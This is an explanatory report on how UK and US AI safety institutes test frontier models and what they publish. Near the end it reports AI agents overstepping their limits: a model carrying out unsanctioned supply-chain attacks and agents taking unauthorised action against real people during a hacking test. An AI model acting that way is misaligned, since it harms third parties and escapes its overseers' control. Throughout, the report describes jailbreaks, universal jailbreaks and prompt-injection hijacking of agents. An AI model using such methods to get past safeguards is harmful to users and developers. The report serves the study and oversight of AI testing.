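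Beers and Toner write that the test took under two hours to run. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run.

Neither side risked a real secret in the trial. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were five rows from CAMEL, a public biology dataset. The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on a test and have hardware enforce the agreement, but not whether either would trust an enclave with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the central aim of protecting confidential assets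 on both sides.

### What a frontier model would need

GPT-2 fits on a single chip, but a frontier model runs on many, so the protection would have to extend across a cluster. Engineers would need to schedule large jobs, track their progress and settle who pays for the computing. They would also have to encrypt the traffic between chips and keep its timing from revealing how the model works. Developers would want to hide the architecture as well. Beers and Toner expected this to take significant engineering, but thought that researchers had already solved the fundamental problems.

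Computing speed is a smaller obstacle, since the encryption slows an H100 by less than 5%. Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review, which depend on people's time, so faster chips would not speed them up.

Some tests would also be hard to run inside an enclave, because its software has to limit the data that leaves and many tests of hacking ability need a connection to the outside world. In the exercise for which it switched off the filters, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times with access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it. Enclaves therefore seem best suited to the automated question sets that make up the UK institute's light tier of testing. Trask, Messing and colleagues are more hopeful about hacking tests. They speculate that an enclave could shut itself down if a model tried to tamper with the test environment,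 which it would detect because the hashes would no longer match.

### Later trials and the American agreement

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts that MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content.

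Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs the model. The design lets a party black out part of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can then accept the code without reading all of it.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted a set-up in which not all of the code could be inspected or checked against the list. Google also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Isaac and colleagues' assurance that Google cannot see the test prompts therefore depends partly on trusting Google.

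The pilot also differed from a government pre-deployment test in that its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had been on general sale since July 2025 and needed only one H100. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies, and *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions classified data as a possible use.

MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that the partners published only the method, so the public did not learn how the model scored. An enclave keeps each party's secrets from the other, but the parties decide in advance who receives the result. They can therefore use an enclave and still tell the public nothing about the model.

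The American institute signed its research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into testing AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. The work will use PySyft, the OpenMined software used in the 2024 and 2026 trials, and NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives effects on jobs and productivity as examples of what the research could help measure, but does not mention tests of unreleased frontier models.

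Two related projects protect other kinds of material. NIST's AITE programme tests volunteered models on unseen data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI, in which outsiders could query a private training dataset without access to the data itself. A method like this might make developers more willing to let the institutes examine training data.

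Beers and Toner concluded from the 2024 trial and an earlier one with a video platform that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. That claim was too strong in early 2025, when the only frontier developer to have tried an enclave had used it for GPT-2. The 2026 pilot supports the claim better, though only for a small model. Beers and Toner also acknowledge that the model's owner could veto any question in the trials up to early 2025, and suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research.

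An owner could also submit one model for testing and release another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that would confirm which model a test ran on. The hardware could also prove that a developer had run automated tests at regular intervals during training.

### Fixing a finding in advance

Even when an institute has a good reason to delay publishing a finding, readers may worry that somebody will alter it in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment addresses this by letting the institute fix the wording of a report now and reveal it later.

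The technique uses the same kind of hash as attestation. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a digest. Anyone with the file can quickly compute its digest, but it is infeasible to recover an unknown file from its digest or to find two different files with the same digest.

Suppose an institute tests a model and writes in a file, "The model gave usable help on 14 of 50 restricted biology questions." It adds a long random string to the file, computes the file's digest and publishes the digest on the day the developer releases the model. With SHA3-512, a common function, readers would see 128 characters and could not work out the finding from them. A year later the institute publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can then recompute the digest and compare it with the one from release day. If somebody had changed 14 to 4 during the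 year, the digests would not match.

The institute publishes the digest *d* = *H*(*F*, *r*), where *H* is the hash function, *F* the finding and *r* the random string, and reveals *F* and *r* later. The random string keeps outsiders from guessing the finding. Without it, someone who knew the finding's wording except for the score could compute the digest for every score from 0 to 50 and see which one matched. If *r* is 256 random bits, they would have to search 2²⁵⁶ possible strings for each score, far too many for any computer.

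The institute can also reveal only part of a report. It would publish separate digests of the score, the method and the dangerous details, then a year later reveal the score and the method but keep the details secret. An allied institute with permission to read the details could privately check them against their digest. The UK institute also writes plans before it gets access to a model, and it could publish a digest of each plan before the test. Readers could then check later whether it had reported the measurements it planned.

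Anthropic already uses commitments for software flaws. Its public ledger lists a SHA-3-512 digest for each flaw, and the company adds information as disclosure approaches. Until Anthropic notifies the software's maintainer, the entry shows only the digest and a date. That date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the digest. Outsiders can therefore be sure only that a file existed by the time its digest appeared in public. An institute using this method would be wise to place its digests somewhere it does not control, such as a newspaper or an independent archive.

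A matching digest shows that a file has not changed, but it does not show that the finding was correct or complete. An institute could also write a mild report and a severe one, publish digests for both, and later release whichever it preferred. A numbered public list with one digest for each test would make that much harder. A digest does not force an institute to release the file, although outsiders would notice if the promised date passed without it.

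Neither the British nor the American institute appears to publish cryptographic commitments to its test findings. If one did, a developer or a minister could still press for milder wording before the institute computed the digest, but any later change to the text would be detectable.

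## What did the reports of 2024 disclose, and what did they leave out?

In 2024 the UK institute published results for five unnamed models. The British and American institutes then published joint reports on two named models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* ranks the upgraded Claude third of 80 tracked models at its release and 157th of 248 in 2026. The reports still matter as a record of what two governments chose to publish about models they had tested.

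### Five models under colour names

On 20 May 2024, AISI (2024) published results for five language models that the public could already use. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, wrote only that they came from "major labs", and gave no reason for hiding the names. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to identify the models or their makers. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers also did not know whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

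The institute disclosed much more about its methods and scores. In the hacking tests, each model attempted 83 public challenges written for high-school students, 12 written for university students and 10 private ones written by experts. The best models solved more than half of the school-level challenges but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised published solutions.

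The models also answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and most models scored about as well as human experts. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. In three of the four subject areas, only two or three experts answered each question, so the human scores were rough estimates.

The institute tested three of the models as agents. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that an expert would finish in under an hour, and none of the longer ones. The institute's safeguard results cover four models but not Yellow. Green complied with up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions when staff asked them without an attack. When staff used a basic attack, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

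Each colour stood for the same model throughout, so a reader could build up a profile of Green, but a hospital or a bank could not use that profile to find out whether it was a Green customer. The AI Security Institute sent each developer detailed findings on its own model. The number of models is also slightly unclear. In October 2024 the institute wrote that it had reported results for four models, without explaining why this differed from the earlier count.

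None of this came from a pre-deployment test. UK AISI had begun such tests by then and promised in May to share more about them "in due course".

### The June 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. The launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, disclosed that the UK institute had tested the model beforehand and had shared its results with the US institute under their agreement of that April. Hersey (2024) reported the next day, in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute before today's launch*, that the UK institute expected to publish part of the results at some point.

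AISI does not appear to have published the results of the June test. A list of research on its website in early 2025 includes both joint evaluations but nothing on that test. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted published tests of two models, "OpenAI o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The second name is ambiguous because Anthropic reused it for the upgraded model of October 2024, which is the one the joint report covers.

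The joint report does contain some scores for the June model, because the institutes compared the new model with the version on sale. In one test, an attack that UK staff had developed against the June model got it to comply with 98.7% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt. The institutes did not say whether staff developed the attack during the June test or later, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic knew of this weakness when it launched the model.

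Outsiders had to guess how thorough the June test was. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quoted Anthropic's statement that the institute had tested a "near-final model". The post inferred that the institute had received only the shallowest kind of access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That is weak evidence, because four months later the US institute had a "helpful only" version of the upgraded model, and the joint report mentions it only in a technical appendix.

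### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded model on 22 October 2024, and the joint report followed on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024), this was the first time the two institutes had shared results of parallel pre-deployment testing. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and wrote up its own results. They compared the model with the June Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not on every test.

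For most tasks, the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task and the available tools, ran the model's proposed command on an isolated computer, added the output to the next message, and repeated the cycle. Staff first tested this set-up on separate practice tasks to find faults that might limit the model's performance.

The UK institute tested hacking with 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10). Attackers can also retry until something works. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 challenges that needed the skills of a technical person with no security training, compared with 82% for the June Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. On 14 harder challenges that needed one to three years of security experience, the upgraded Sonnet solved 36%, the June Sonnet 29%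 and GPT-4o 0%.

Staff then helped the model with three challenges it had failed, to find out how far it was from solving them. In one, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses in a target system but could not exploit the weakness in the system's encryption, even with hints. In another, it failed to write a working attack even after staff had supplied the right strategy and part of the code. An outsider learns more from these failures than from the percentages, because the failures show where the model got stuck.

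The US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of them within ten attempts, one challenge fewer than the best comparison model (35%).

In biology, the US institute tested the model on 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public question set on practical laboratory research. Its report shows the scores in bar charts but does not give the numbers. The model was weaker than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about level with them at reading tables. With software tools, it was slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute also tested biology, but wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

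*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found that the results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions". The safeguard results support this better than the biology results do. The American institute's questions covered ordinary research skills, and it stated that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. The UK findings might have settled whether the model was dangerous in biology, but the public never saw them.

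**Software.** The US institute gave the upgraded Sonnet nine machine-learning problems and scored it on a scale where 0% meant no improvement on the starting solution and 100% meant matching the best human result. It averaged 57%. The summary gives 48% for the best comparison model, but the detailed table gives 46%, and the institute found no statistically significant difference between the two models. In the UK institute's tests, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded on 66% of software engineering tasks and 47% of general reasoning tasks. The best results from the other models were 64% and 35%. UK staff warned that they might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

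**Safeguards.** The UK institute tried attacks it already knew, without adapting them to the new model. The attack developed against the June Sonnet worked on 77.8% of requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful questions, on the first attempt, and on 97.8% within five attempts. It barely reduced the model's capability, as measured by accuracy on difficult science questions, which fell from 60.6% to 60.1%. A simple template aimed at agents raised the share of harmful tasks the model agreed to carry out from 12.9% to 84.4%.

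The US institute tried four attacks and had another model grade the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). When staff asked harmful questions directly, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each attack, at least half scored 4 or 5. The institute reported that the grader matched staff scores exactly on 32 of 50 sample answers and came within one point on 47. Staff had adjusted the grader using those same 50 answers, so it may have agreed with staff less often on new ones.

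The UK institute concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers, and that other public models were vulnerable too. It published this unwelcome finding about a named product on sale, but identified the attacks only by labels such as "Known Attack #1".

The institutes cautioned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and expected users to find better ways to use the model and bypass its safeguards than testers could in a limited period. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an academic catalogue entry, accordingly records test results but no conclusion about safety.

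### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published that day, disclosed that the two institutes had tested a version of the model, but their evaluations were "not included in this report". The institutes published their own account that month.

The report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covered hacking, biology and software but not safeguards. The institutes tested an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so customers would have learned little about the released product from an attack on it. The early version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted their software to help the model recover from such errors, and noted that a version better at using tools might score higher.

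The institutes repeated most of their earlier tests and reran the upgraded Sonnet for comparison, so the table gives two sets of scores for the same Anthropic model.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November report | Upgraded Sonnet, December report | o1, December report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US, Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK, Pass@10) | 90% | 90% | 79% |
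| Hacking, one to three years' experience (UK, Pass@10) | 36% | 46% | 46% in the summary, 36% in the detailed results |
| Machine-learning problems (US) | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| Machine-learning tasks (UK) | 5% | 2% | 2% |

For its December report, the US institute gave each model ten attempts per machine learning problem, up from five in November, and let it take more steps. It also published results for eight problems, although the text mentions nine. Readers can compare models within either report, but a comparison across the two partly measures the change in method and doesn't show that the upgraded Sonnet became worse at machine learning.

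The two figures for o1 on the harder UK challenges, 46% and 36%, contradict each other. The institute listed 13 such challenges. Six of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 gives 36%, the figure in the detailed results. An outsider cannot tell which is right without the record of each attempt, which the institutes did not publish.

In biology, o1 scored below human experts on four of the five question sets and about level with them on the fifth, which tested reading tables. The US institute also rewrote 200 multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences as open questions, and o1 and most of the other models did worse on these. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the correct length was 379. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate a model's ability, while strict marking of open questions may understate it. The UK institute again withheld its biology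 findings.

o1 did better on the UK institute's general reasoning tasks. It succeeded on 57%, level with o1-preview (58%). The institute called its software and reasoning results "fairly strong" considering the early version's faults.

Two passages show that the institutes knew more than they published. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how its abilities might carry over to real operations. The report describes this review but leaves out the opinions. The UK institute also mentioned "additional testing" of o1-preview, in which the model warned users that a technique might set off security alarms and advised them how to avoid that. The institute expected o1 to be able to do the same, but gave no further details of the earlier test.

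### What one score can support

The o1 report gives the model's Cybench score as 45.0 ± 8.0. The model solved 18 of the 40 challenges, or 45%, at least once in ten attempts. The 8.0 is the standard error, an estimate of how much the score would typically vary if the institute had drawn a different set of 40 similar challenges.

The standard error depends on the number of challenges and how evenly they split between successes and failures. With 45% solved, the standard deviation across challenges is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.497. The institute divided this by √39, the square root of one less than the number of challenges, to get 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points. Two standard errors either way, a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence, gives a range from 29% to 61%.

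The best comparison models, o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet, each scored 35.0 ± 7.6 percent, solving 14 of the 40 challenges. Their ranges overlap o1's so much that the scores alone do not establish that o1 was better. But the institute also published every model's result on each challenge, and o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, and four more challenges than each of these two. If o1 and one of these models were equally good, and each of the four challenges was equally likely to be won by either, o1 would win all four one time in 16. This is fair evidence, though not conclusive, that o1 was the stronger model on this test.

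The challenge-by-challenge results also showed how o1 compared with human teams. Among the challenges o1 solved, the longest first solve by a human team had taken 75 minutes. The model failed all 16 challenges whose first human solve had taken longer.

An outside reader cannot tell how much higher o1 could have scored. The institute stopped each attempt after 100 messages, and o1 was still solving new challenges when the other models had mostly levelled off. The standard error does not account for the message limit or the design of the agent software.

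The score also doesn't show how the released version of o1 would have performed. Anyone could test that version on Cybench, because the challenges are public. But the US institute had modified the testing software and fixed faults in some challenges, so a different result might come from those changes, from changes to the model or from chance. Because the challenges are public, a model may also have seen the solutions in training, and the US institute had no private set of challenges to check for this.

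The score is weakest as evidence about real attacks, because competition challenges have hidden answers designed to be found, whereas staff and software defend a company's network against intruders. The report includes no experiment on whether o1 helps people break into systems they otherwise couldn't, so it doesn't show whether the release made cyber-attacks more likely.

### What the joint reports left out

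The table lists what the two reports disclosed and withheld about the tests and the developers' part in them.

| Item | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task content | Public sets named; a few UK hacking tasks described briefly | Public sets named; a few UK hacking tasks described briefly |
| Private test sets | Sizes given (32 hacking tasks, 115 questions on criminal activity); most contents withheld | Size given (32 hacking tasks); most contents withheld |
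| Prompts | One sample hacking prompt and the full US grading prompt; attack prompts withheld | One sample hacking prompt |
| UK biology findings | Withheld | Withheld |
| Version tested | A pre-release version; no account of how it differed from the released one | An early version without all its protections; not otherwise identified |
| Length of access | "A limited period"; no dates | "A limited period"; no dates |
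| Kind of access | "Helpful only" version used for grading; no statement on whether staff also tested its abilities | No statement on whether staff had a "helpful only" version |
| What the institutes told the developer | "Initial findings" before release; contents not given | "Initial findings" before release; contents not given |
| What the developer changed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whether the developer reviewed the text | Not stated | Not stated |
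| Whether release depended on the result | Not stated | Not stated |

The institutes had good reasons to withhold the attack prompts and the private tasks. The omission of the biology findings is harder to judge. UK AISI did not explain it in either joint report, though it has said in general terms that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. In May 2024, however, it published chemistry and biology scores for five models, broken down by subject, without revealing the questions. Those models were anonymous and already on sale, so the institute may have been more cautious once it had to name the product. It may also have run different and more sensitive tests by the autumn.

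Publishing the dates of access after launch would have done little harm, and outsiders need them to work out whether a model's low score came after a week of automated questions or a month of expert effort. The kind of access matters too. If staff ran the capability tests on a version that refused dangerous requests, some failures might have been refusals rather than a lack of ability.

The most important omission is what effect the tests had. Both developers received findings before release, and one of the UK institute's attacks got the upgraded Sonnet to comply with nearly every HarmBench request within five attempts. Anthropic might have strengthened the model in response, judged the weakness acceptable because rival models shared it, or run out of time. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledged the joint testing, but readers can't tell from the joint report which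 of these happened. One sentence on what changed after the findings would have shown the public whether the testing made the product safer.

The institutes also did not disclose whether Anthropic or OpenAI had seen the text in advance or could ask for cuts. The Sonnet report is evidence that a developer could not, or did not, block harsh findings about its safeguards. It is poor evidence on whether the institutes made cuts that readers could not detect, such as removing all mention of a test.

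The institutes ran one other joint exercise that autumn, with their counterpart in Singapore. NIST described it as a way to learn how to run benchmarks together. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was already public, so the exercise revealed nothing about pre-deployment testing.

The two joint reports covered a small part of the work. In November 2024, officials said the UK institute had tested 16 models in its first year, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year ahead of statutory powers* (Hersey, 2024). The officials did not publish a list, so outsiders could not tell which of the 16 had appeared in the May update, identified by a colour, and which had not appeared.

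## What has been published since 2025, and how much testing stays unseen?

Most of what the public has learned since January 2025 about government tests of particular models has come from the UK and US institutes and from developers. The UK institute has published pooled results from many unnamed models and reports on a few named ones. The US institute has reported on Chinese models. Developers have described some of the government's tests of their own products. The two institutes do not appear to have published another joint report on an American model since the two they released in 2024.

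### Pooled results from more than 30 systems

The largest disclosure is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The UK government hoped the report would "build trust" and "promote openness", according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Many of its charts track the best score so far on one kind of task, so a model raises the line only if it beats every earlier one. The share of hour-long software tasks that the best models could finish rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the best success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

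Readers cannot identify individual models with any confidence. AISI wrote that "we do not label specific models or companies" and that it did not intend to compare them. Readers can make some guesses by matching the charts, which place each model at its first release date, with public release dates. The Trends Report also mentions the first model to complete an expert-level hacking task, and a later AISI post dates that event to April 2025 or afterwards. But several models may fit one date, and for some older models AISI tested a later version than the one first released.

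The lack of names matters most for safeguards, because customers choosing between systems would want to know which are harder to attack. The institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with many different harmful requests, in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. On one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got it to help with biological misuse. On another, released six months later, the same job took more than seven hours and a new attack.

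The Trends Report includes biology results, which the institute had withheld from both joint reports. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that just over half succeeded with a model.

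The institute did not identify a product, as in May 2024, when it published biology scores for five unnamed models. It withheld the details of its high-risk tasks.

The Trends Report also does not separate pre-deployment tests from other tests. The institute had access to some systems before their public release, or with safeguards that differed from the public version, but did not identify which. The report therefore shows how fast the whole field is moving, but almost nothing about what testers found in a given model before its launch. The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its blog listed no second one by late October 2026.

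### British reports on named models

The UK institute does name models in its shorter posts. On 26 November 2025 it published findings from its alignment tests, which look for signs that a model would act against its users' intentions. The summary lists three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. The public learned of this pre-deployment test two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

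In 2026 the institute reported on the hacking ability of two American models. It published its results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview within about two weeks of the model's announcement on 7 April, before general release. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared at the end of April, after release. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was generally available and Mythos was not.

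AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges. AISI also tested it on a more realistic task, "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

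Three successes in ten attempts is a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% by a standard method for small samples. The result still shows that the model could complete the task, which no earlier model had done.

The institute acknowledged that its simulated network had no staff defending it and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show whether the model could break into a well-defended company. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment. Institute staff expected it to score higher with more computing power.

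AISI's post on Mythos covers only hacking, with nothing on biology or how well Anthropic's safeguards held. AISI did not state when it started testing or what it told the company. On GPT-5.5, it reported one of the strongest results it had seen and the second complete run through one of its simulated attacks.

The September 2026 post reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute has also published bad news about itself that it could have kept confidential. In an incident report, it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test in 2026. It followed this on 23 October with an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

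### American reports on Chinese models

The US institute's reports on particular models since 2025 have all been about Chinese ones, which follows from its instructions. CAISI explained in its first such report that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to "publish evaluations" of frontier models from China. According to NIST, the same plan gave it the task of working with leading American developers. Chinese models are also easier to access. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the institute can run them on servers it controls without anyone's permission.

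The first report, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates".

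The 8% figure measures resistance to only one common technique. Three months later, the UK institute reported that its experts had broken the safeguards of every system they tested. The figure supports the claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker, but not the claim that American safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

On 12 December, CAISI published a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but behind the leading American ones.

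The next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows what independent testing can add to a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's results put the model about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The difference came largely from the choice of tests, which CAISI had fixed in advance. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. One would expect a wider gap on the private test if public questions had leaked into training, but a harder test could also produce it.

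To turn many tests into one number, the institute used a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The institute chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then rescaled ability so that each additional 400 points meant ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would have about 14 times the odds of success, or a 93% chance.

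These reports also included findings favorable to Chinese models. The institute found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that no publicly available attack had hijacked agents running on that Chinese model. The assessment is dated 8 July but quotes a share value from 17 July, so the institute must have finished or revised the text after that date.

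American models appear in these reports for comparison. An appendix on GLM-5.2 gives scores on nine tests for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. The institute ran the three American models with their developers' filters off, an option ordinary customers did not have. Evidently it can publish scores from privileged access, but since 2024 it has not published a report explaining what such scores mean for the safety of the American model itself.

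The two institutes worked together again on Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the assessment does not name.

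Lack of time does not seem to be what prevents similar reports on American models. The institute spent one week on Kimi K3, with a narrower set of tests, and about five weeks on Kimi K2 Thinking. The 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet took four weeks.

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports are both dated after the June 2026 halt on publication. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some results still reach the public through a partner, however. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed under a research agreement with the centre, which had chosen the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally right about half the time, and most answered even when they had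 recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Those results came from Scale, whose head of policy said that analysis and policy decisions were for the government.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers usually mention government testing in a system card, if they mention it at all. The mention can be brief, as in OpenAI's card for o1, which gave no results from the testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more in September 2025, when each described weaknesses that the institutes had found and the changes that followed. A law firm's summary, Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, dates both accounts to 6 October, but NIST had already pointed readers to them in September.

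The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its user. American testers found two new weaknesses that could, in certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. Their attack combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for misleading the AI agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

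British testers examined the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They had versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and they could read the reasoning of the system monitoring conversations. They found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, retraining its filters and enforcing its rules more strictly.

Anthropic's account covers its "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen conversations with a model for harmful content. Both institutes attacked several versions of these filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their findings included a universal jailbreak. Anthropic adjusted some filters and changed the system's design.

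These accounts link findings to repairs, which the 2024 joint reports did not. They are good evidence that testing made some products safer, but the developers wrote them and chose what to include. Whittaker's summary mentions no weakness that a company decided to leave alone or could not fix. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the UK institute's director, reported that its biosecurity work with the two companies had uncovered "dozens" of weaknesses. He did not list them, so outsiders cannot check them against the repairs.

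### Counting the American tests

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that its institute had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", but there are far fewer public reports. The table lists those devoted to particular models, including two that came out after the announcement.

| Date | Model | Developer | Status when the institute tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the UK) | Anthropic | Unreleased |
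| 18 December 2024 | o1 (with the UK) | OpenAI | Unreleased |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Released, with public weights |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Released, with public weights |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Released, with public weights |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Released, with public weights |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Moonshot AI | Released, weights not yet public |

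Five of the reports came out before the announcement and cover seven models. If all seven count towards the total, at most about one in six evaluations had led to a public report by then.

The published share is probably smaller. NIST gave its figure of more than 40 right after describing what its agreements with developers allow, so "such evaluations" may exclude Chinese models, which the institute tested without needing an agreement. If so, only the two joint reports of 2024 count, which is less than one in twenty. Both came out before the institute changed its name.

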